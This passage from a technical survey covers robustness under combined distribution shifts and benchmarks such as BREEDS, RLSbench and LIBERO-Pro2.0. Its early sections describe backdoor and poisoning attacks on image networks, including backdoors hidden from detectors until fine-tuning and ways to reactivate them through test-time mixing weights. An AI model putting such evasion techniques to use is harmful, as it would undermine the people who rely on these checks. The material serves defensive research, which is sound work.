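The table gives the percentage of triggered images that received the attacker's chosen class. Each range covers five adaptation methods and two triggers.

| Dataset | Without the attack | With the attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 2.8–3.6 | 79.3–95.9 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 0.1–1.0 | 66.9–93.5 |
| ImageNet-C | 0–0.1 | 88.5–97.0 |

A service without labels might detect attacks by monitoring how often it predicts each class, which is also how Lipton and colleagues detect label shift. Earlier attacks aimed at whole classes made the model predict the target class noticeably too often. On CIFAR-10-C, these attacks shifted the distribution of predicted classes by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of more than 0.03, compared with 0.006 for the new attack.

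The attacker's images must be in the same batch as the victim's, and their perturbation budget was 16/255, twice the usual one for CIFAR-10. All five methods adjust batch-normalisation layers, which lets the attacker influence many numbers. If a system sets only a few mixing weights, the attacker can influence far fewer numbers, so it should be harder to make the system respond to an arbitrary trigger. It may be much easier to steer the system towards a candidate that already has a backdoor.

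### Backdoors under other shifts

Attackers who poison the same training set can reduce each other's success. In *Backdoors Stuck At The Frontdoor*, Datta and Shadbolt (2022) let attackers add images with their own triggers and false labels to a shared training set. On CIFAR-10, a single attacker's trigger produced the chosen class 89.8% of the time. With 100 attackers, the average success rate was 12.1%, close to the 10% expected by chance. *Widen The Backdoor To Let More Attackers In* (2021) had earlier reported that each attacker's success dropped when others joined with the same poisoning rate.

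This does not protect the user. The attackers could no longer control the network's errors, but it still classified only 15.5% of the triggered images correctly. Datta and Shadbolt treated this low accuracy as a problem to solve in their work on low-loss subspaces. Attackers can also cooperate. In a related experiment, 100 attackers who all chose the same class succeeded 99.8% of the time.

Part of the weakening may come from each attacker poisoning less of the training data, since under the paper's formula each attacker's share is inversely proportional to the number of attackers. Overlap between the triggers also matters. When the 100 attackers used triggers whose pixel vectors were orthogonal, the attacks' success rate stayed near 10%, but the network classified about 58% of the triggered images correctly.

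Stylizing the images to add a domain shift did not weaken a single attacker's backdoor, but it further reduced the success of 100 attackers. Adversarial perturbations still lowered accuracy on the true classes in these tests. Some defences designed for one attacker made the group more successful.

The mutual weakening is not universal either. Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*, installed several backdoors in one network with little loss of accuracy on clean images. Existing defences left an average attack success rate of 64.48% on CIFAR-10 and 84.28% on GTSRB, a traffic-sign dataset. The researchers' own defence, BaDLoss, lowered them to 7.98% and 10.29%.

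A large change of visual style can also disable a backdoor. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) hides a backdoor in a pretrained network so that it activates only after a victim fine-tunes the network on clean data. When the victim fine-tuned on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, the trigger switched 45.22% of eligible images to the target digit. In the same networks, it switched only 1.07% of the handwritten digits in MNIST. When the victim fine-tuned on MNIST instead, the rate was 0.04%, although accuracy on clean digits reached 99.39%.

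But the user cannot count on such a large shift. When the attacker prepared the backdoor with one collection of aerial images and the victim used another, the trigger still switched the predictions of a ResNet-50 for 87.46% of images. On tissue images from a hospital not included in fine-tuning, it switched 71.81%. An attacker who expects handwriting could prepare the backdoor with handwritten digits. The MNIST result therefore applies to a poorly matched attack, and it covers only one target digit.

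### Does averaging weights remove a backdoor?

Whether a backdoor still works after averaging depends partly on where it is. If it is confined to one task vector τₖ, the mixing weight λₖ scales it along with everything else in that vector. As a rough linear model, suppose the correct class leads the attacker's class by 4 points in the network's scores, and the full backdoor adds 10 points to the attacker's class. The trigger then works only if λₖ is above 0.4, so it works in an equal average of two networks (λₖ = 0.5) but not in one of five (λₖ = 0.2). Real networks are not linear in their weights, so the threshold could be very different, but this scaling is the basic reason to expect averaging to help.

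If the backdoor is in the shared starting network θ₀, no choice of λ reduces its weight. Jin and colleagues show that checking this network before fine-tuning may not reveal the backdoor. On one set of aerial images, the trigger's success rate was 0.01% before fine-tuning and 87.05% afterwards. Two standard detectors flagged none of five hidden backdoors before fine-tuning, and afterwards one detector flagged a single network. These experiments did not average networks, but if several developers fine-tune the same compromised network, a soup of their results could inherit the backdoor from each fine-tuned network.

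Test-time selection gives attackers another way to attack. In the linear example, averaging five networks equally gives the compromised one a weight of 0.2, which is too low for the trigger to work. An attacker who can also influence the mixing weights could submit images on which that network is very confident, raising its weight above 0.4 and reactivating the backdoor.

### Limits, robust statistics and random choice

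One defense is to limit how far the parameters can move. Nguyen and Nguyen tested an adaptation method that keeps a moving average of the weights, which reduces the effect of each update. This lowered their attack's success rate to about 13%. When the attacker also blurred, cropped or flipped the malicious images while preparing them, the success rate rose to about 41%, even though the attacker had not designed the perturbations to defeat the averaging. Averaging over time removed much of the effect of the original, brittle attack, but the effect of the second attack was more consistent and accumulated.

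A selection system could similarly cap how much each mixing weight changes per batch. With a cap of 0.05, the attacker in the opening example would need about six batches to lower a weight from 0.75 to 0.45. The cap would slow a justified change just as much. Limiting distance in weight space also doesn't guarantee a limit on harm. For example, in the rotation-trained compressed subspace, accuracy on clean images ranged from 19.0% at the centre to 59.6% at the best point.

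Robust batch statistics, such as the median, replace averages that a few extreme inputs can distort. If a fifth of the values in a batch are malicious and arbitrarily large, they can move the mean by any amount. They can move the median only to the 62.5th percentile of the ordinary values, which is a shift of about a third of a standard deviation if those values are normally distributed. The attack still succeeded about 80% of the time against MedBN, which uses medians in batch normalisation. Nguyen and Nguyen explain that shifts computed for ordinary batch normalisation carry over to the medians. Small shifts in many channels may be enough for the attack to succeed.

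Discarding uncertain inputs did not stop the attack, because the malicious images had even lower entropy than ordinary ones. The attack succeeded more than 76% of the time in every setting against the two tested methods that filter by entropy. Selection rules that reward confidence may therefore be vulnerable too.

Choosing at random among parameter sets prevents the attacker from knowing which network to target. In the example where each perturbation fools only one of two networks, a fair random choice halves the attacker's success rate. Evidence from Croce and colleagues is less encouraging, though it concerns random noise and image changes rather than random parameters. For the defence in the last row of the table of adaptive defences, accuracy under attack was 58.4% with randomness and 56.4% without it. Both were lower than the 59.4% reached by the fixed network alone.

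Choosing at random also helps only if the candidates fail on different perturbations. The distance penalty in a compressed subspace pulls the networks together, which probably makes them more likely to share failures. If the attacker can resubmit an image until the attack works, even choosing with equal probability between two networks with no shared failures gives little protection, because an attack that fools one of them has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent tries.

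## Benchmarks that apply several shifts at once

Most results so far come from tests of one shift at a time, or of two shifts that a research team chose for its own method. Several benchmarks now test many methods on combinations of shifts under the same rules. Their results are easy to misread because a system can look robust by one measure and fragile by another.

### Measures of robustness

| Measure | Definition | What it can hide |
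|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | Mean accuracy over all the tested shifts | Complete failure under one of them |
| Worst-shift accuracy | Lowest accuracy under any tested shift | Performance under all the others |
| Drop from clean accuracy | Accuracy on unshifted data minus accuracy under shift | Low accuracy to begin with |
| Gap to oracle selection | Accuracy with the best available parameter set for each shift, minus accuracy with the set the system chose | A poor choice of candidates |
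| Weakest-single gap | Accuracy under a combination of shifts minus accuracy under its hardest part | Low accuracy on the hardest part |

The last measure comes from *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a benchmark for robots. If C is a set of shifts and p(C) is the success rate when all of them occur together, the weakest-single gap is

Δ(C) = p(C) − min over c in C of p(c)

Suppose two hospital systems each choose among several parameter sets. The figures are invented percentages.

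| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 95 | 80 |
| New scanner | 85 | 70 |
| Noise | 55 | 65 |
| New scanner and noise | 50 | 52 |
| Average of the three shifted tests | 63.3 | 62.3 |
| Worst-shift accuracy | 50 | 52 |
| Drop from clean accuracy to the average | 31.7 | 17.7 |
| Average with oracle selection | 75 | 64 |
| Gap to oracle selection | 11.7 | 1.7 |
| Weakest-single gap | −5 | −13 |

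System A has better average accuracy and a better weakest-single gap, and system B is better on the other three measures. B is more accurate than A when both shifts occur, but its weakest-single gap is worse because it is much more accurate than A under noise alone. B's gap to oracle selection may be small because its candidates are so similar that the choice hardly matters, rather than because it chooses well.

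The weakest-single gap can be negative even when two shifts do not make each other worse. For example, if each shift independently causes failure in 30% of cases, the system succeeds in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of cases when both occur, and the gap is −21 points.

The ranking of real models also depends on the score used. *ControlledShifts* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) tested networks that predict the paths of vehicles. Its "quality" score compares a network's errors with those of a simple predictor that knows neither the map nor the other road users. Its "stability" score compares the network's errors with its own errors when there is no deliberate shift. Averaged over three shifts, the network Wayformer had the highest quality, 2.80, but a stability of only 0.95. The simple predictor, whose quality is 1 by definition, had the lowest quality of the five models and the highest stability,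 1.03, though it had little accuracy to lose.

Navarro and colleagues split about 45,000 recorded driving scenes in three ways, so that the test set had the most background traffic, the most safety-critical situations, or unusual road layouts. They tested these shifts separately and averaged the scores. The safety and road layout test sets share roughly 1,100 scenes, about 9% of their combined total, so a network trained without either set could be tested on both shifts at once on these scenes.

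Rankings can also depend on how severe a shift is. In *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on clean and very slightly noisy handwritten digits, then tested them at ten levels of noise. For each training method, they picked the networks that did best at level 4. The table gives accuracy in percent for ordinary training and for two methods designed for unseen domains.

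| | Small network, level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 | ResNet-50, level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 77.8 | 47.7 | 26.5 | 97.4 | 84.0 | 54.8 |
| Mixup | 93.2 | 84.1 | 69.2 | 85.4 | 49.2 | 26.6 |
| CAD | 94.1 | 78.7 | 58.6 | 78.8 | 50.6 | 30.5 |

In the small network, CAD and Mixup perform almost equally at noise level 4, but Mixup is more than ten points ahead at level 6. In the larger network, ordinary training beats both. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern when CIFAR-10 photographs became darker and noisier together. A parameter set chosen with a small labelled sample may therefore no longer be the best one if the shift grows slightly worse after the sample was taken.

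### New subpopulations within old classes

*BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2020) is a controlled test of task shift in which the labels stay the same but cover different subclasses at test time. It groups ImageNet classes into superclasses, then randomly divides the members of each superclass between training and testing. A network might learn "dog" from poodles and terriers and then have to recognise Dalmatians.

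ImageNet's classes belong to WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings that is a poor guide to what things look like. For example, it groups umbrellas and roofs as "coverings". Santurkar and colleagues therefore rearranged the hierarchy so that the classes in each group looked reasonably alike and groups at the same level were about equally broad. Their four tasks range from 13 very broad superclasses with 20 original classes each to 17 superclasses of living things with four original classes each.

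The training and test images come from one dataset, so a change of camera or collection method cannot explain a loss of accuracy. All the superclasses are also the same size, which rules out label shift at that level.

To check that the tasks were fair, the researchers showed people training images from two unnamed superclasses and asked them to sort test images between them. People did only slightly worse on new subpopulations than on familiar ones, and on two of the four tasks the difference was within the margin of error. Standard networks lost more than 30% in accuracy in most cases. The comparison somewhat favors people, because they chose between two groups while the networks chose among 13 to 30.

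Retraining a network's last layer on labelled images of the new subpopulations recovered only part of the lost accuracy. The earlier layers apparently had not learned some of the features that the new subpopulations require. Adjusting only the last layer at test time may therefore not be enough for this kind of shift, whereas a change in class proportions needs only new biases in that layer. Adversarial training and other changes to the training procedure brought small improvements but sometimes reduced accuracy on the original subpopulations.

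### Skewed classes in a new domain

Garg and colleagues reuse all four of these tasks in RLSbench, along with ten other datasets of images, text and tables. For the BREEDS tasks, the test images come from new subpopulations, from the newly collected photographs of ImageNet-V2, or from both. RLSbench also changes the class proportions, so the hardest versions combine label, domain and task shift.

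They draw the new proportions q from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over sets of proportions:

q ~ Dirichlet(α p₀(1), …, α p₀(K))

Here p₀(k) is the original share of class k in the target data, and a smaller α gives more skew. With two equally common classes, one class ends up with less than a tenth of the data in about 0.2% of draws when α = 10 and about 62% when α = 0.5. Combining 56 pairs of source and target data with five levels of skew (including none) and two random draws at each level gives 560 pairs.

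Garg and colleagues trained more than 30,000 models to compare 13 adaptation methods with an unadapted network. Many of the methods beat the unadapted network when the class proportions changed little or not at all. At α = 0.5, however, all of them did worse than it in the pooled results except Noisy Student, in which a network learns from an earlier network's predictions. As described earlier, this happens because methods that match or normalise the data treat a change in class proportions as a change in appearance.

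The proposed remedy balances the classes in both datasets during adaptation, using predicted labels for the target data, and then reweights the network's outputs by the estimated target class proportions. This often raised accuracy by 2 to 10 percentage points when class proportions changed greatly, and changed it by less than half a point when they stayed the same.

Rebalancing rarely did harm. Reweighting slightly hurt three of the methods when there was little skew, but helped every method on images when there was a lot. It worked even though the estimators of class proportions assume pure label shift, which does not hold for these data. On images and tables, adapted networks also gave better estimates than the unadapted one. These results support handling appearance and class proportions separately, as the earlier scanner and epidemic examples suggested.

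No method was best in every setting. With both corrections, FixMatch, which trains on confident predictions, did best on images, and a method that aligns the features of the two domains did best on tables. On text, it was best to leave the network unadapted and only reweight its outputs. At the most extreme skew, recomputing batch normalisation and applying both corrections often beat more elaborate methods. Three methods designed for changing class proportions often did worse than no adaptation.

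RLSbench also directly measures the gap to oracle selection. Training produces a new parameter set after every epoch, so deciding when to stop means choosing among parameter sets. Garg and colleagues normally chose with labelled source data. Choosing with target labels instead changed accuracy by about 2 points on images and about 8 on tabular data. A paper that used target labels to decide when to stop, without reporting it, could therefore show a gain on tabular data as large as most of those from rebalancing and reweighting.

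The combinations are still artificial in that the class proportions change independently of the images' appearance, because the researchers skew the classes by resampling each target dataset. In an epidemic, the two changes may be linked, for example if overcrowded hospitals take more scans with portable machines.

### Misleading, rare and unseen attributes

Jeon and colleagues combine three problems in the training data: misleading correlations, attribute values that rarely appear and attribute values that never appear. Each of their five controlled datasets has three attributes besides the label. Applying one problem to one attribute gives nine cases, applying two different problems to two different attributes gives 18, and applying all three problems, each to a different attribute, gives six. That makes 33 cases per dataset and 165 across the five. Three datasets of wildlife, satellite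 and tissue images bring the total to 168. The researchers tested 26 algorithms and trained more than 100,000 models.

Average accuracy fell as the number of problems rose from one to three. Jeon and colleagues plotted this result only for dSprites and CelebA, because the other datasets did not have enough images to keep the training sets the same size. The misleading correlation was the exception. It was harder alone than the other two problems together, and adding either of them to it made almost no difference to accuracy, so its combinations have a weakest-single gap close to zero.

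A simple calculation suggests why. In dSprites, the network has to recognise three shapes, and in the misleading training data 99% of the images have the colour that goes with their shape. A network that uses only colour is therefore right 99% of the time in training, but only a third of the time in the test data, where shape and colour are independent. A new background can hardly lower the accuracy of a network that already does not use shape.

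Methods that helped with one type of shift tended to help with the others. In the controlled datasets, PnD, which combines several expert networks to counter misleading correlations, averaged 68.2% over all the types of shift, compared with 62.4% for a plain ResNet18. L2D, designed for unseen data, averaged 66.4%. On the three real-world datasets, however, both methods did worse than the plain network when trained from scratch (50.0% for PnD and 52.7% for L2D, against 53.9%). None of these shifts involves an attacker, so the results do not contradict the evidence of conflicts between types of adversarial attack.

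Jeon and colleagues conclude that simple data augmentation, such as random crops and colour changes, works best overall. The table shows where this holds, giving average accuracy in percent. "Pretrained" networks started from weights trained on ImageNet.

| | Controlled data, from scratch | Controlled data, pretrained | Real-world data, from scratch | Real-world data, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
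| Plain ResNet18 | 62.4 | 81.5 | 53.9 | 61.6 |
| Plain ResNet50 | 60.1 | 82.6 | 52.6 | 67.8 |
| Augmentation (four methods) | 69.8 | 83.7 | 51.2 | 68.3 |
| Methods against misleading correlations (three) | 64.7 | 77.8 | 47.9 | 61.5 |
| Methods for the worst-off groups (two) | 61.6 | 78.5 | 44.3 | 63.3 |
| Methods for unseen domains (four) | 63.2 | 80.7 | 53.4 | 67.8 |
| Methods for general distribution shift (three) | 60.5 | 81.0 | 47.6 | 63.9 |

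When models were trained from scratch, augmentation clearly led on controlled data, but all four augmentation methods did worse than the plain ResNet18 on real-world data. With pretraining they led again, though perhaps only narrowly. The paper states that every method is based on ResNet18, yet the memory use it reports for augmentation on the wildlife images equals that of ResNet50. If those runs used ResNet50, augmentation gained only half a point on real-world data.

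Pretraining made a much larger difference than any of the special methods. This is partly because the controlled training sets have only 49 to 1,600 images, so a network has little chance to learn good features from them.

Jeon and colleagues also tested seven foundation models, large general-purpose models, without training them on the task. The models date from 2021 (CLIP) to 2024 (GPT-4o, among others), so the scores don't show how well the models of late 2026 perform. The seven averaged 82.3% on the controlled data and 32.2% on the real-world data. Unfamiliarity with the material explains much of the difference. After fine-tuning, the open model LLaVA-1.5 rose from 4.6% to 91.1% on wildlife images and from 16.3% to 72.7% on satellite images, well above every smaller network in the study.

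The untrained models' scores also include some oracle selection, because the researchers report results for the question wording that gave the highest accuracy on each dataset's test images. On dSprites, the wording could change LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 49.0% to 86.4%.

### Combined shifts in robotics

LIBERO-Pro2.0 tests policies that control a simulated robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. It applies 22 shifts before the robot starts, such as a different object colour, and 20 while the robot works, such as an obstacle appearing in its path. The researchers tested 17 policies on single shifts and five of them on 20 combinations, using eight tasks.

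Three combinations cut success to between 9.2% and 12.9%, although each shift alone left it between 69.6% and 99.2%. All three include a change to the geometry of the object and the opening it must fit into. The table compares two of them, and another combination without this change, with the success rate expected if the shifts caused failures independently, which is the product of the success rates under the separate shifts. All figures in the table are percentages.

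| Policy | Opening and object colour: predicted | Measured | Opening and arm–gripper timing: predicted | Measured | Colour, table texture and lighting: predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 65.6 | 12.5 | 48.4 | 12.5 | 82.8 | 80.8 |
| π₀.₅ | 64.8 | 12.5 | 58.7 | 12.1 | 80.3 | 86.7 |
| Anchor-Align | 62.9 | 10.0 | 57.7 | 11.3 | 69.2 | 75.0 |
| FastWAM | 73.2 | 9.2 | 67.2 | 11.7 | 76.4 | 75.0 |
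| Cosmos Policy | 86.8 | 12.9 | 71.5 | 11.7 | 93.5 | 86.7 |

The prediction is within seven points of the result for every policy on the purely visual combination in the last two columns, but it is 36 to 74 points too high on the other two combinations. The true discrepancy is slightly larger, because the product counts a policy's ordinary failures once for each shift.

These collapses may come from the test rather than the policies. All the scores are close to 12.5%, which is one task in eight, and it would be odd for five different policies to each fail seven tasks because an object changed colour. Perhaps the combined version made the opening much harder or impossible to use in seven of the tasks. People checked the altered tasks in six rounds, but probably not the combinations, because the evaluation set they checked had 335 tasks, and eight tasks with 42 single shifts each already make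 336.

The five policies succeeded 15% to 21% of the time when an object blocked the place where the robot had to put something, but 60% to 81% of the time when the robot's own state was also disturbed. A second disturbance should not make a task so much easier, which suggests a mismatch between the single and combined tests.

Some failures do not follow the one-in-eight pattern. The policy π₀.₅ succeeded 65.3% of the time when it had to recover from a disturbance, and 94.2% of the time when someone reworded the instruction during the task. With both, it succeeded 17.5% of the time, compared with about 61% expected if the effects were independent. The two shifts may really interact, but confirming this would require repeating the single and combined tests with exactly the same settings.

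The timing of a shift also matters. The policy LingBot-VA succeeded 56.7% of the time when the target container had moved before the task began, but 29.2% when it moved during the task. A system that chooses its parameters only at the start would miss a change that happens during the task.

*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares methods for reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from rewards. It implements 17 methods designed for robustness and uses 273 settings that perturb the robot's body, sensors, commands, timing and goals. In the main comparison, the robust methods scored 10.3 points higher than ordinary ones on a normalised score under the mildest quarter of the shifts, and 5.1 points higher under the strongest quarter.

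The shift a method was designed for did not reliably predict where it did best. For example, a method designed for disturbed observations also did best under disturbed actions. This fits Jeon and colleagues' finding that gains can carry over between shifts.

Chen and colleagues tested two of the strongest methods under compound shifts. A hopping robot faced changes in its physics, motors, external forces and delays, and a robot arm that pushes objects faced changes in physics, observations, control rate and goal position. In both cases, the combined shift lowered the score more than any single shift did, to less than half of its original value. For the hopping robot, delays alone removed about two thirds of the score, so the more informative result is that the other shifts lowered it further. Unlike the misleading correlations in the image experiments, the hardest shift here did not completely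 dominate the others.

### Which shifts the benchmarks cover

| Benchmark | Label shift | Domain shift | Task shift | Adversarial | Backdoor | Shifts combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BREEDS, from Santurkar and colleagues | No | No | Yes, new subpopulations | No | No | No |
| RLSbench, from Garg and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes, through BREEDS | No | No | Yes, up to three kinds |
| Concurrent shifts, from Jeon and colleagues | Partly, in the wildlife and satellite images | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
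| *LIBERO-Pro2.0* | Not applicable | Yes | Partly, unfamiliar objects of a known kind | No | No | Yes, 20 combinations |
| RobustRLlib, from Chen and colleagues | Not applicable | Yes | Partly, moved goals | Yes | No | Yes, on two tasks |
| ControlledShifts, from Navarro and colleagues | Not applicable | Yes | No | No | No | No |

None of these benchmarks covers all five kinds of shift, and none includes backdoors. BREEDS and RLSbench include adversarially trained networks, but only to test them under other shifts. Datta and Shadbolt's experiments covered all five kinds except label shift in the standard sense.

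The benchmarks also provide little evidence on how to choose among parameter sets. RLSbench tests methods that adapt one network, and neither it nor the study by Jeon and colleagues includes model soups, compressed subspaces or hypernetworks. The closest method is PnD, which uses several experts. It did well on controlled data when trained from scratch, but with pretraining it scored almost four points below a plain ResNet18.

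Size is one obstacle to a complete benchmark. Five kinds of shift can form 26 combinations of two or more, and with three levels of severity for each kind there are 1,024 conditions, including single shifts and the clean condition. Attacks add to the computation because researchers have to generate them again for every system.

A developer could build a smaller benchmark from the BREEDS tasks in RLSbench, which already combine three kinds of shift. They could add a backdoor trigger to some of the training images and an adversarial attack at test time, then test a few combinations thoroughly. To tell whether the shifts interact or their effects just add up, they would need to measure each shift's effect alone and in combination, on the same images and at the same severity.
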